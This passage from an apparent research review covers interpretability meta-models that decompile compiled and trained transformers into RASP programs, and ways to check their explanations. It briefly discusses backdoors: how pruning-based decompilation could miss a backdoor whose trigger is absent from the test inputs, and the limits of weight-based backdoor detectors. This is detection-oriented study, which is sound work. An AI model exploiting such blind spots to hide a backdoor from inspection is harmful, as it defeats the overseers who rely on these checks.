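Compiled weights therefore follow regular patterns. The test "equal" produces a diagonal block, while "less than" would produce a triangle. A map on a one-hot variable becomes a lookup table.

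Compilation also loses information. Tracr combines consecutive maps, so adding 1 and then adding 2 becomes a single table that adds 3. The weights no longer show that the program did this in two lines.

### Generating random programs

*Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis, and *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) describe the two documented decompilers. Both studies generated random RASP programs, rejected the unsuitable ones, compiled the rest, and paired each set of weights with its source code.

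Thurnherr and Riesen's generator keeps a pool of variables, which initially contains tokens and indices. It repeatedly picks an operation, fills in arguments of the right type from the pool, and adds the result to the pool. It picks operations more often if they are more common in hand-written programs. At first, variables stay in the pool after use, so that several later lines can build on them. After a while, the generator starts removing variables as it uses them, and it stops when only one is left. This one is the program's output. A five-line program could arise like this, with removal starting at the second line:

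| New line | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|
| a = select(tokens, indices, <) | tokens, indices, a |
| b = selector_width(a) | tokens, indices, b |
| c = sequence_map(+, indices, b) | tokens, c |
| d = select(tokens, c, ==) | d |
| e = selector_width(d) | e |

Thurnherr and Riesen rejected programs that caused errors in Tracr or had more than 15 lines. They also rejected programs that aggregate certain sequences over several tokens, because Tracr compiles these incorrectly, and programs with more than two sequence maps, because these could take minutes to compile instead of less than a second. The final collection has about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines, which compile to transformers with 8 to 42 weight matrices.

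Baker's generator never removes variables. It adds a set number of lines, chooses the end of the longest chain of operations as the output, and deletes every line that doesn't contribute to it. This shortens programs by 30% on average, so the generator discards those that end up too short. Generating a program took about 10 milliseconds. Compiling one with 30 instructions took about 200 milliseconds on average, but some took up to 15 seconds and others never finished. Baker stopped any compilation that took longer than 60% of the previous ones. With 12 processor threads, this produced about 55 program-transformer pairs per second.

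Rejecting programs makes the collections less representative of RASP as a whole. A decompiler trained only on programs that compile quickly may do worse on others, and testing would not show this because the test sets leave out the same programs.

Many random programs also do nothing useful. If the inputs are the numbers 1 to 5, for example, the test "less than 6" is always true. Baker chose constants from the same range as the inputs to make such tests less common, but the programs, especially the longer ones, still often gave the same output for every input. *TracrBench* instead uses language models to write RASP programs, as test cases for interpretability methods. These programs probably do something useful more often, but random sampling can easily produce the hundreds of thousands that a decompiler needs.

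### Different programs for the same weights

Even a perfect decompiler couldn't always reproduce the original code. For example, two lines that don't depend on each other can come in either order. One solution is to match the lines of the predicted and true programs in whatever way gives the best score, but there are 15! (about 1.3 trillion) ways to match two 15-line programs.

Baker instead put the lines of every program in a standard order. Lines that are fewer sequential operations from the input come first, and ties are sorted alphabetically. The trained decompiler followed this order in all the outputs Baker inspected. Thurnherr and Riesen do not describe a standard order.

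Programs can also differ in more than their order and still compute the same function. Thurnherr and Riesen ran 10,000 of their programs on 1,000 inputs. Only about 5% were exact duplicates, but about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program.

Some of these programs may even compile to the same weights. For example, the histogram program could have a third line that replaces each count with its absolute value, while another program could instead keep positive counts and replace all others with zero. Counts are never negative, so both functions have the same lookup table, and the two programs should have the same weights. A decompiler then cannot determine which one Tracr compiled.

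The same program can also appear in both the training and test sets. Thurnherr and Riesen generated their 1,000 test programs separately, but they used the same generator and mention no check for copies of training programs. With 533,000 training programs, there are more chances of a match than in the sample of 10,000.

### Scoring the output

Token accuracy is the share of program tokens that a decompiler predicts correctly, position by position. Functional equivalence means that the predicted and original programs give the same outputs on all tested inputs. The two scores can disagree, as the three-line program with absolute values shows. Thurnherr and Riesen represent each line by four tokens, one for the operation and three for its inputs, some of which may be blank. The program therefore has 12 tokens:

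| Decompiler's output | Token accuracy | Functionally equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Identical program | 100% | Yes |
| Replaces negative numbers with zero instead of taking absolute values | 92% | Yes |
| Tests for "not equal" instead of "equal" | 92% | No |
| Omits the last line | 67% | Yes |

The second and third outputs each have one wrong token, but only the third computes the wrong function. For "hello" it gives (4, 4, 3, 3, 4). The last output has the lowest token accuracy but still computes the correct function.

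Token accuracy penalizes a decompiler especially heavily for omitting an early line, because all the later lines move up one place and are compared with the wrong lines. Some tokens, however, are easy to predict. For example, selector width takes only one input, so two of the four tokens in its line are always blank.

Functional equivalence is usually the more useful score, but it doesn't show that a decompiler has found the right algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected result, while the other two find duplicates by counting. They made 100 transformers from each program, with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate.

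They then compared the transformers' hidden representations, using a score that is close to 1 when two groups of transformers are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they clearly differ. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. If a decompiler produced a counting program for a transformer that sorts, the program would pass a test of functional equivalence but describe the wrong algorithm.

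### Most tokens but few complete programs

Baker split the weights of each compiled transformer into tokens of up to 512 numbers, labelled by type. Baker then trained a meta-model with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch to take these tokens as input and predict up to 15 lines of code, each with an operation, three arguments and the name of the result. The meta-model did not receive its own earlier predictions as input.

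With 300,000 programs, meta-models with 125 million and 377 million parameters both overfitted. Baker enlarged the collection to 900,000 programs and trained a meta-model with 774 million parameters. This still overfitted slightly until the collection included programs with numbers as inputs, not just text. The best version had a token accuracy of 73.04% on programs outside the training set, but reproduced very few of them completely:

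| Tokens correct | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| All | 0.4% |
| Over 90% | 13.3% |
| Over 80% | 32.6% |
| Over 70% | 58.4% |
| Over 60% | 81.1% |
| Over 50% | 95.4% |

Even among the training programs, the meta-model reproduced only about 10% completely. Adding noise to the weights and randomly hiding 30% of the input reduced overfitting but didn't improve the results. The main obstacle was probably extracting programs from weights, not the program format, because a separate network that compressed programs and then rebuilt them was 94% accurate.

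The meta-model had the most trouble with maps. In one typical output, it missed three of them. It predicted only one map where the program had two in a row. Other missed maps ran in parallel with an aggregate, and Tracr had combined the two operations into one MLP.

These failures may have different causes. Parallel operations write to separate entries of the token vectors even when they share an MLP, so a better decompiler could tell them apart. But if Tracr merged two consecutive maps into one lookup table, no decompiler could reliably recover both lines, and Baker's score would count an unavoidable loss as an error.

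Baker also lists the mistakes in 12 outputs. The six with a token accuracy of at least 80% have the right number of lines but contain wrong functions, variables or operations. All six with 60% or less have missing or extra lines. This pattern is expected from a score that compares programs position by position, so some of the low-scoring programs may be more accurate than they appear.

Baker didn't test functional equivalence, so the 0.4% probably understates how many outputs would work. However, the maps in Baker's printed examples name a function, such as addition, without giving the constant to add. If the meta-model's outputs have the same format, even a perfectly reproduced program could be incomplete.

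### Generating one token at a time

Thurnherr and Riesen used an encoder-decoder transformer based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. They turned each weight matrix into one token by flattening it, adding information about its shape, position and role, and padding the result with zeros. The encoder processes these tokens, and the decoder generates the program one token at a time. The model has four encoder layers, four decoder layers and roughly 30 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as the transformers it decompiles.

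Neither decompiler is built to respect permutation symmetry. This matters less for compiled transformers than for trained ones, because Tracr's fixed procedure arranges the weights consistently.

Thurnherr and Riesen tested their decompiler in two ways. In one test, it predicted each token after receiving the true preceding tokens. In the other, it generated the whole program alone, using its own earlier output:

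| Result for 1,000 test programs | Given the true preceding tokens | Generating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Runs without errors | 60% | 91% |
| Functionally equivalent | 41% | 73% |

Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that the decompiler did better without the correct tokens because working from its own output lets it stay consistent with its earlier choices. Suppose a program starts with a map and a select that don't depend on each other, and the decompiler predicts "select" as the first token. If it is then given the true first token, "map", it predicts the arguments of the map. The resulting line combines "select" with arguments meant for a map, so it doesn't run, even though only one token is wrong. When the decompiler works from its own output, it completes the select and then writes the map, which gives a correct program in a different order.

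This would also explain why so many programs failed despite high token accuracy. Given the true preceding tokens, the decompiler predicted at least 90% of the tokens correctly in about 85% of programs and at least 68% in every program, but only 60% of the programs ran.

The 73% functional equivalence rate is the best evidence that a meta-model can recover working programs from compiled weights. In nearly two thirds of these cases, the code differed from the original. In the one example Thurnherr and Riesen give, the decompiler confused the same two functions as in the scoring example above, but the difference had no effect. They don't report how many of the other programs used a substantially different algorithm.

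The figure also lacks a baseline. Many random programs compute the same functions, so a decompiler could sometimes be right by outputting a program for a common function, such as a constant. A control that gives the decompiler the wrong weights would show how often this happens.

A correct program may still be hard to understand. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that a person can take several minutes to work out what 5 to 12 lines of RASP do, and they don't consider the output human-readable.

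### Comparing the two results

Baker's 73% is the share of correct tokens, while Thurnherr and Riesen's figure is the share of programs that compute the right function. The closest common measure is the share of programs reproduced exactly, on which Baker's decompiler scored 0.4% and Thurnherr and Riesen's scored 26% when generating alone.

Their programs were probably easier, so this doesn't show that their design is better. Their programs have at most 12 lines and two sequence maps, while Baker's have up to 15 lines. Length alone can make a large difference. If a decompiler predicts each token correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will reproduce a 20-token program 54% of the time and a 75-token program only 10%. The studies also used different program formats and sets of functions. Testing both decompilers on the same programs would show which design is better.

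Generating programs token by token probably also helped Thurnherr and Riesen. Baker suggested this but did not have time to try it. Baker also suggested checking each line for errors and replacing any invalid token with the meta-model's next choice. This could increase the share of programs that run, although a valid program can still be wrong.

Lauro Langosco (one of Baker's supervisors) and several coauthors submitted a related paper, *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability*, to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations. Atkinson describes this line of work as more ambitious than most research on meta-models.

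*Meta-Models* (2024) builds on the work of Langosco and colleagues, but its meta-model takes a language model's activations as input instead of the model's weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts programs from small trained transformers without a learned meta-model.

### Why not reverse the compiler by hand?

A programmer who knows how Tracr works could probably write a decompiler without any machine learning. For the histogram, the decompiler would find the diagonal block in the attention head and output a select with the test "equal". It would then detect that the head and MLP together count the selected tokens, and output a selector width. Similar rules would cover the other operations, and the decompiler could read each map directly from its lookup table.

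A decompiler like this would need no training data and would presumably make fewer mistakes than either learned decompiler. It could check its answer by recompiling the program and comparing the weights. Merged maps would still be a problem, but the decompiler could write them as a single map that computes the same function.

Baker rejected this approach because it would work only for transformers compiled by Tracr. Ordinary trained networks rarely contain exact diagonals or clean lookup tables. Baker hoped that a learned decompiler would be easier to extend because it might cope better with approximate patterns.

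This is a good reason to try a learned decompiler, but the results so far don't show that it works. Both decompilers learned from exact compiled weights, so they may depend on Tracr's regularities just as much as hand-written rules would. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability*, a LessWrong post, similarly attributes the success of such meta-models to supervised training on compiled transformers and calls for attempts to go beyond compiled transformers.

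Another option is to change how transformers are trained so that fixed rules can convert them into code. According to its abstract, *Learning Transformer Programs* trains a modified transformer with ordinary gradient-based optimization, then automatically converts it into a readable program. This method needs no learned decompiler, but it can't explain a standard transformer that is already trained. Baker describes the paper differently, as a hand-written decompiler for Tracr's output, which doesn't match the abstract.

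The objection is right for compiled transformers alone, where a hand-written decompiler would be the better tool. Compiled transformers are useful for research on meta-models mainly because each one comes with a known program, which makes errors easy to measure. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method. To go beyond this minimum, Baker also trained decompilers on compressed versions of compiled transformers and on transformers trained to imitate them.

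## Moving from compiled transformers to trained ones

Compiled transformers are unusually orderly because Tracr gives each variable its own entries in the token vectors. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of these transformers' weights and activations are zero, and that no two features share a direction.

Trained networks usually have few weights that are exactly zero, and they often store more features than their vectors have entries (superposition). Suppose a token vector has two entries and the network has to store three features. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. If only the first feature is active, the vector is (1, 0). A neuron that detects the second feature takes the dot product of this vector with (−0.5, 0.87) and gets −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. The network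 can therefore keep the three features apart as long as they are rarely active together. But neither entry stands for a single feature, and the weights that use these features are no longer mostly zero.

*Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, a blog post by the developer of the 2024 decompiler, calls Tracr's transformers "super unrealistic" for this reason. It warns that the decompiler won't work on trained networks and that the whole approach might not either.

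### Compressed and distilled transformers

Baker tried to close the gap in two steps. The first, an idea from Lindner and colleagues, kept Tracr's attention heads and MLPs but halved the length of the token vectors. A trained matrix W expands the short vector before each block, and its transpose shortens the block's output. Both matrices can then be multiplied into the block's own weights. In the triangle example, W has the rows (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87). A compiled weight column (0, 1, 0), which uses only the second feature, becomes W·(0, 1, 0)ᵀ = (−0.5, 0.87)ᵀ. The zeros disappear, but the block still computes almost the same function.

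To train W, Baker used the original transformer as a teacher and penalized differences between the two models' blocks. With this penalty alone, the compressed models gave the teacher's answer only 70.5% of the time on average. Adding a penalty for differences in the final output raised this to 97.8%. Baker kept only models that gave their teacher's answer more than 90% of the time and whose blocks also matched closely. The second condition matters because many random programs give the same output for every input, so a model could match its teacher's output without doing the same computation.

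Baker made 150,000 compressed transformers, which took 20,000 to 25,000 CPU hours. A meta-model with 377 million parameters overfitted, and its loss on new programs rose from the start of training. Versions with 125 million and 42 million parameters did the same. Baker suspects that training W leaves random variation in every network's weights, which lets the meta-model memorize individual networks. Adding noise, hiding 30% of the input and lowering the learning rate prevented the overfitting.

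For the second step, Baker kept the compressed architecture but started every weight from a random value and trained them all to imitate the teacher. This produced 71,000 "natural" transformers in 5,000 CPU hours. The results got worse with each step:

| Transformers | Number of programs | Tokens correct | Programs with all tokens correct | Programs with over 80% correct | Programs with 50–70% correct |
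|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 900,000 | 73.0% | 0.4% | 32.6% | 37% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.4% | 0.3% | 16% | 49% |
| Distilled from scratch | 71,000 | 60.2% | 0% | 1.0% | 81% |

The collections also shrank at each step, so the table doesn't show how much of the decline comes from the weights being harder to decompile. Baker considers 60.2% impressive for networks trained from scratch. However, about four fifths of the programs scored between 50% and 70%, and a meta-model that usually predicted the most common token for each position could produce a similar cluster. Without a baseline that ignores the weights, it is hard to tell how much the meta-model learned from them.

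The distilled transformers also differ from ordinarily trained ones. Their loss compares each block with the corresponding block of the teacher, so it determines which layer performs each step of the program. Ordinary training rewards only the final output, so the steps can be arranged in any way that produces it. Baker acknowledges that the distilled models are more constrained than conventional ones.

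Baker suggests starting from the meta-model already trained on compiled transformers, so that it needs fewer examples of trained transformers, which take a lot of resources to produce. Reordering neurons could also create more examples, but Baker didn't have time to work out how to do this for attention heads.

### Semi-synthetic transformers

Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer to have the causal structure of a known program, instead of training it to copy each block's output. They assign each step of the program to a component of the transformer, such as an attention head. They then run the transformer on one input, replace a component's activation with its value from another input, and train the transformer to respond as the program would to the same change at the matching step.

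For example, suppose a program computes a = 3x and then outputs a + 2. For x = 1, the output is 5. Replacing a with 15, its value for x = 5, changes the output to 17. If researchers copy the activation of the component assigned to a from the transformer's run on x = 5 into its run on x = 1, the transformer should also output 17.

Other components could still interfere. Suppose two unassigned components each compute x, and the next layer adds one and subtracts the other. They cancel out, so the transformer passes every test on the assigned component. But copying just one of them from the run on 5 changes the output from 5 to 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a penalty for any change in the output caused by swapping an unassigned component. They call the method Strict Interchange Intervention Training.

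InterpBench contains 86 such transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained transformers. In the 16 main models, swapping an unassigned component almost never changed the output, but setting some of these components to zero did. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the known structure isn't entirely correct, though researchers widely regard zeroing as an unreliable test.

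These networks are better test cases than compiled ones, but making enough of them for training data takes a lot of computation. Each took about 1 to 8 hours on a GPU, and even at one hour each, a single GPU would need 17 years to make a collection as large as Baker's compressed one. Sun and Toneva used the technique to make their sorting and counting transformers, but making variants adds networks without adding programs. Each model is also very small and performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues say this gives the models too few features to show superposition, so they still differ from ordinary trained transformers in an important way.

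### Rewriting a trained transformer as a program

A fixed procedure can decompile some ordinarily trained transformers without a meta-model. Xinting Huang, Aleksandra Bakalova and colleagues describe it in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They rewrite the whole transformer as a very long program in a dialect called D-RASP, then remove everything that isn't needed.

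The rewriting relies on the fact that a transformer's first token vectors are sums. Each is tE + pP, where t and p are one-hot rows for the token and its position, and E and P are tables of learned vectors. In the notation used earlier for attention, the score between positions i and j is therefore

(tᵢE + pᵢP) M (tⱼE + pⱼP)ᵀ

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one of which is tᵢ(EMEᵀ)tⱼᵀ. The matrix EMEᵀ has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, and its entries show how strongly each token attends to each other token. The other three terms pair tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions. D-RASP turns each term into a select operation.

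This removes the superposition problem for these tables, because their rows and columns stand for tokens and positions instead of arbitrary directions. It also removes some of the symmetries that make weights hard to compare. For example, changing Q and K without changing M leaves all four tables unchanged.

Layer normalization prevents the terms from separating into fixed tables, because before each block it divides each token vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which differs from input to input. The method assumes that replacing this standard deviation with a constant barely changes the transformer's outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that if the replacement is exact, the D-RASP program computes the same function as a transformer with the GPT-2 design.

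The full program for a four-layer transformer with four heads per layer has 16,201,616 lines. Every attention head makes a new version of every earlier variable, and the MLP then makes a version of each of those, so the number of variables grows tenfold in each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a select for every pair of variables, which makes about 4 million per head in the fourth layer.

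Pruning makes the program readable. The method gives each connection a gate and replaces the connection's signal with a learned constant when the gate is closed. Training then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original's. Pruning starts with connections between whole components and only later separates them into individual selects and variables, so the method never writes out all 16 million lines.

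Finally, the method replaces the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple primitives where possible. For instance, a matrix close to the identity can become the test "key equals query". Primitives replaced 34% of the select operations and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. A person has to interpret the rest from their tables or from examples of their inputs and outputs.

A program counts as faithful if it makes the same predictions as the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. To match on an input, it has to agree at every position that the transformer was trained to predict. The 90% threshold is a common-sense choice. The final programs matched on 95% of inputs on average.

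### Short programs from trained networks

The 16-million-line program came from a transformer trained to find the most frequent character in a string. Pruning cut it to three lines. The shortened program averages the one-hot vectors of all the characters, uses each character's share as its score, and applies softmax. For "abbcb" the shares are 0.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c, so the answer is b. The program from a one-layer transformer trained on the same task started at 56 lines and ended up equivalent to this one.

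Another transformer had learned to copy strings in which no character repeats. Its program first records, at every position, which character came before. To continue a copy of "cat" after writing "a", it finds the position whose previous character was "a" and outputs the character there, "t". Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism in language models and named it an induction head.

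Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested whether they still worked on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they tried many training settings and kept the model that generalized best:

| Tasks | Generalized to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
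| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were binary addition, copying strings with repeated characters, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. The five languages that generalized but could not be decompiled all depended on the original layer normalization.

The link between generalizing and being decompilable is strong but not exact. For each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, the researchers retrained one model with ten seeds. Of these 80 models, 56 generalized and 56 could be decompiled, but they weren't always the same ones. On one task, two models could be decompiled although none of the ten generalized.

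A model that doesn't generalize might be hard to decompile only because it behaves erratically on long inputs. To test this, the researchers took six such models that were almost perfect on short inputs and tried to match them on short inputs alone. This worked for three. For the other three, replacing the layer normalization still eliminated nearly all agreement, so even their correct answers seem to come from a more complicated process.

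This is much better evidence about trained transformers than Baker's distillation results, because the networks were trained in the ordinary way and the programs are tested against them. But the method has to run each network and optimize its pruning separately, whereas a trained meta-model needs only one pass. Pruning also keeps only what matters on the inputs used for it. If a network had a backdoor and none of those inputs contained the trigger, pruning would probably remove the backdoor from the program, yet the program could still match the network more than 90% of the time.

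Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, because its training data is so varied. They suggest that language models may contain small programs for particular tasks, and see induction heads as a promising sign of this.

### Training transformers to be convertible

Transformer Programs, the modified transformers in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoid the messy weights by restricting what training can produce. As *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains, each attention head takes its query, key and value from single variables, and each position attends to exactly one other, the closest if several match. During training, each head has a set of probabilities over which variables to use, and these gradually sharpen until only one option remains. The trained model can then be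 converted directly into Python.

These models performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size on tasks that included sorting and recognizing names in text. But they struggled with longer inputs, and training often failed to find a perfect solution that a person could have written in the same format. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports that accuracy can fall as the choices become discrete, and that some programs with perfect test scores fail on other inputs. One program correctly counts seven occurrences of a token but cannot give the answer, because seven isn't among its output labels. Readable code presumably makes such an error easier to explain.

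### The size of the subject network

For a different task, Atkinson used a 400-million-parameter meta-model that takes in about 400,000 weights. It has about 1,000 parameters per input weight, the same ratio as the 2024 decompiler. At that ratio, a decompiler for a language model with 8 billion parameters would need 8 trillion parameters. The ratio might fall for larger subjects, since any decompiler needs some minimum size to write code, but Atkinson considers it unclear whether a meta-model can ever be smaller than its subject.

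The weights also have to fit into the meta-model's input. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights and a context window of 131,072 tokens, so at one weight per token it could take in only 0.0016% of its own weights. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* considers packing 4,096 weights into each token, because the model's token vectors have 4,096 entries. Even then, only 6.7% of the weights would fit, and the whole model would need about 2 million tokens.

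Packing weights this densely may also work badly. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries about 17 bits of information, which leaves most of a 4,096-number vector free for the model's own calculations. Filling the vector with weights would use up that space. iter.ca instead proposes a "weight oracle", a language model that answers questions about weights after a learned function converts them into suitable vectors. Lower precision or a singular value decomposition could shrink the input further, but both lose information.

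A meta-model could also examine a large model in parts. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* considers single layers or attention heads much more tractable than whole models. Examining parts separately would limit the questions a meta-model could answer, because a mechanism such as an induction head uses heads in two layers. LoRAcles reduce the input differently, by taking in only what fine-tuning changed.

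Researchers could also divide the weights by mechanism instead of by layer. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen inputs, such as the one that completes "import numpy as" with "np". Repeating the search with different random seeds gave similar mechanisms, which suggests that they are not artefacts of a single run. However, the largest model that anyone had fully decomposed this way was a four-block transformer.

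### The shortage of labelled networks

Researchers compiled programs into transformers because they lacked trained transformers with known mechanisms. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* names only one fully described trained transformer, which does modular addition and took the researcher Neel Nanda weeks to analyze. Atkinson points out that the problem is circular, because anyone who could already label ordinary networks reliably would not need a meta-model.

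A meta-model can need many labeled networks to answer even a simple question. Atkinson trained recurrent networks with 5,000 parameters to recognize either any string of a's or only those of even length, then trained a meta-model to tell which. Its squared error was 0.72 after training on 60,000 networks, 0.08 after 120,000 and 0.008 after 640,000.

One way to get labels is to choose the behaviour in advance. iter.ca suggests training networks to follow randomly generated flow charts, then training the oracle to recover each chart from the weights. But a network can give the right answers without following the steps in the chart, just as Sun and Toneva's transformers solved one task by either sorting or counting. Gupta and colleagues' method would enforce the steps, but it would take much more compute per network.

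iter.ca also suggests using existing interpretability methods to label ordinary networks. The labels would then contain those methods' mistakes, and the meta-model might learn to reproduce them. D-RASP could similarly supply programs for trained transformers, but only for those that it can already explain.

Any collection of networks built to train a meta-model will differ from the networks people want to understand, and even small differences can matter. In another experiment, Atkinson retrained the last layers of 60,000 image classifiers, each to recognize one of 1,000 classes, and trained a meta-model to name the class. With up to 400 reordered copies of each classifier in the training set, the meta-model's top ten guesses included the correct class 86.2% of the time. For classifiers that had learned two classes instead of one, the top ten included both only 8.1% of the time.

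General-purpose language models don't need labelled networks, because nobody has to train them for the task. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra decompiled a network that plays the video game Breakout, without running the network. The programs they wrote gave the same output as the network in every board situation, even when the models were told nothing about the game.

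But a language model wrote the network's weights; they were not learned through training. In the two successful Breakout networks written this way, only 4% and 6% of the weights are non-zero, and the median sizes of those non-zero weights are 10 and 30. In a network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, nearly all the weights are non-zero, with a median size of 0.08. Decompiling the sparse networks is therefore closer to decompiling Tracr's output than to explaining a trained network.

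## Checking an explanation produced by a meta-model

A meta-model can produce a fluent, specific explanation that has little to do with the network it supposedly describes. The evidence needed to confirm an explanation depends on what kind of claim it makes:

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The network's optimizer was Adam | The meta-model's error rate on other networks with known optimizers |
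| Behaviour | The network rejects any list that contains a repeated number | The network's outputs on inputs chosen to test the claim |
| Mechanism | The network sorts the list before checking it | The effect of changing the component that supposedly does the sorting |

Evidence that a network has a property doesn't establish the mechanism behind it. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model that detects backdoors from a network's weights, and acknowledges that the model relies on statistical correlates of backdoors instead of the backdoor mechanism. The model's error rate can support the claim that a network probably has a backdoor, but not an account of how the backdoor works.

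The following checks run roughly from the least work to the most:

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Guess the answer without the weights | The guess is as accurate as the meta-model |
| Use another network's weights | The explanation stays the same or scores just as well |
| Use random or untrained weights | The explanation is just as detailed or scores just as well |
| Apply a symmetry that preserves the function | The explanation changes |
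| Hold out a whole family of networks | Accuracy drops sharply on that family |
| Intervene on the named component | The network's behaviour doesn't change as predicted |

Only the intervention tests a proposed mechanism directly. The other checks can expose a bad explanation, but passing them doesn't show that a mechanism is correct.

### Guesses and swapped weights

Researchers can measure how much the weights contribute by giving a similar model the same question and background information, but not the weights. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for a related method, in which one language model answers questions about another's activations. For example, the target model processed a text that mentioned a country, and the second model had to name the country's currency. Across six kinds of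 fact, a Llama model was right 64% of the time with either the activations or only the text. A Ministral model was right 61% of the time with the activations and 68% with only the text. The questions therefore couldn't show whether the method revealed anything about the target model. When the two models had different knowledge, the answers often reflected what the second model knew.

Guessing can also match a method that has access to weights. In the household text game used by Swadha and colleagues, an agent revised instructions for the base model over several rounds of feedback. With the revised instructions, the base model's success rate reached 65% when the agent had an adapter and 67% when it had none.

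Researchers can detect a meta-model that ignores its input by giving it a different network's weights and checking whether its performance changes. This control hardly changed the soft-prompt writer's score, but it considerably raised the loss of *LoRAcle*. Researchers can also turn this check into a matching test. Suppose a meta-model describes 20 networks trained on different topics, and a judge tries to match each description to its topic. A judge who matches them at random would get one right on average, and five or more right only about 0.4% of the time. The networks should otherwise be as similar as possible, so that no other difference reveals the topic.

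### Random networks

An explanation method should give different results for a trained network and a random one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) found that common scores for a related method often do not differ in this way. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. A language model reads texts in which a feature is active and describes the feature. The language model then uses this description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in other texts are the ones that activate the feature.

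Heap and colleagues applied this method to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also made random versions by replacing each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. In a separate control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell to about chance.

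A random transformer can still preserve information about its input. If one of its features is active only on the word "the", a description of that feature can be accurate even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while features in random models usually stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found learned features in a trained model, though it may still have found some.

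The same control, a random network, would be useful for meta-models that take weights as input. Random matrices with the same means and variances as the trained weights are a harder test than the network's initial weights, which a meta-model might recognize by their size alone. If the meta-model describes a random network as confidently as a trained one, its confidence is not evidence that a network has learned anything. A meta-model trained only on working networks may well do this, because its training data included no networks that had learned nothing.

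### Symmetries and unfamiliar families

Reordering a network's neurons, or storing an adapter's update as a different pair of factors, should not change any explanation of the network's behaviour. An explanation of a mechanism may need to use the neurons' new positions, but it should describe the same steps. After positive scaling, only claims about the weights themselves, such as their norm, should change.

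Swapping two neurons in the same layer along with all their weights leaves a network's function unchanged, so a meta-model's explanation should stay the same. However, a meta-model that gives every network the same description also passes this check. Researchers should therefore also make a similar change that does alter the function, such as swapping the two neurons without their outgoing weights. If the meta-model is describing the computation, its explanation should then change.

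Testing a meta-model on families held out of its training shows whether it has learned something general. As with model zoos, the right family to hold out depends on where people will use the meta-model. Scoring each kind of network separately can also reveal a failure to generalize. The detector in *Weight Oracles* had an AUC of only 0.74 for backdoors that used a different pathway through the network, which suggests that it had learned to recognize particular pathways. All the backdoors in that study had single-token triggers, so the results don't cover triggers that depend on meaning.

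### Two programs with the same outputs

Two of the programs that Sun and Toneva wrote for checking lists show why checking a claimed mechanism requires interventions. For lists of three numbers, each from 1 to 3, the sorting program puts the list in descending order, adds 0, 1 and 2 to the first, second and third entries, and answers "yes" if the results are all equal. The counting program replaces each entry with the number of smaller entries in the list and answers "yes" if no count repeats.

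For (3, 1, 2), the sorting program gets (3, 2, 1) and then (3, 3, 3), while the counting program gets (2, 0, 1). Both output "yes". For (1, 2, 2), the sorting program ends with (2, 3, 3) and the counting program gets (0, 1, 1). Both output "no". The programs agree on all 27 possible lists, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

An intervention can. An investigator runs the network on (1, 3, 2) and saves the first entry of the list that goes into the final check. The investigator then runs the network on (3, 1, 2) and replaces the same entry with the saved one:

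| | Sorting program | Counting program |
|---|---|---|
| List before the final check, for (1, 3, 2) | (3, 3, 3) | (0, 2, 1) |
| List before the final check, for (3, 1, 2) | (3, 3, 3) | (2, 0, 1) |
| After replacing the first entry | (3, 3, 3) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Answer | Yes | No |

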